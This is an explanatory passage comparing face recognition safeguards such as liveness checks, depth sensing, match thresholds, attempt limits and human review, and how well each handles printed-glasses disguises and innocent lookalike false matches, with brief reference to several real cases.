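Someone who runs a face recognition system can also control the camera, the rules for a match and what happens afterwards. These safeguards solve different problems:

| Safeguard | Worn accessories | Innocent false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness check | Helps only if it also rejects disguises | No help with a real lookalike |
| Depth sensing | May help, since printed colours don't change the shape of a face | Little help when the stored pictures are flat photographs |
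| Stricter threshold | Makes impersonation harder and dodging easier | Reduces them, but misses more true matches |
| Limit on attempts | Helps if the accessory rarely works | Little help, since one search can be enough |
| Human review | Helps if the reviewer can see the wearer | Needs evidence other than resemblance |

Some liveness checks ask the person to blink or turn their head. Others look for signs of a copy, such as the edge of a sheet of paper, the dots of a print or the glare of a screen. A working check would have stopped the Ningbo camera from treating a face on a bus as a pedestrian. But liveness checks may not stop someone wearing printed glasses, because the wearer is a live person who can blink on request. The simplest remedy is to require people to take their glasses off.

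Liveness checks can also fail at their main task, as they did with plain photographs on a laptop screen in the 2026 reflection experiment.

A depth sensor measures the distance to many points on the face, for example by projecting a pattern of infrared dots and recording how the face displaces them. A sheet of paper or a phone screen is flat, so the system can reject it. Printed glasses can pass this check because the real face behind them has normal depth. They may still fail if the system also compares the shape of the face or uses an infrared camera, in which the printed colours can look quite different. A solid mask or a 3D-printed piece is harder to exclude with a depth sensor because it is not flat.

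A stricter threshold removes weak matches but not strong ones. Robert Dillon's false match had a confidence of 93%, so only a threshold above that would have excluded the match. Investigative searches don't apply a threshold.

How much a limit on attempts helps depends on how often a single attempt works. The formula for false matches in a large gallery also applies here, with attempts in place of stored faces. With a limit of five attempts, an accessory that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, and one that works one time in six has about a 60% chance. Glasses that work 88% of the time will probably need only one attempt. Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes, because the same glasses on the same face tend to fail in the same way.

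Human reviewers can spot a man in printed glasses more easily than a false match with an innocent lookalike, because the resemblance can mislead them as well as the software. For lookalikes, evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as height, bank records or time cards, is much more useful than comparing the same two pictures again.

The reviewer's decision also has to reach everyone who might act on the alert, which it failed to do at Kenwood High School.
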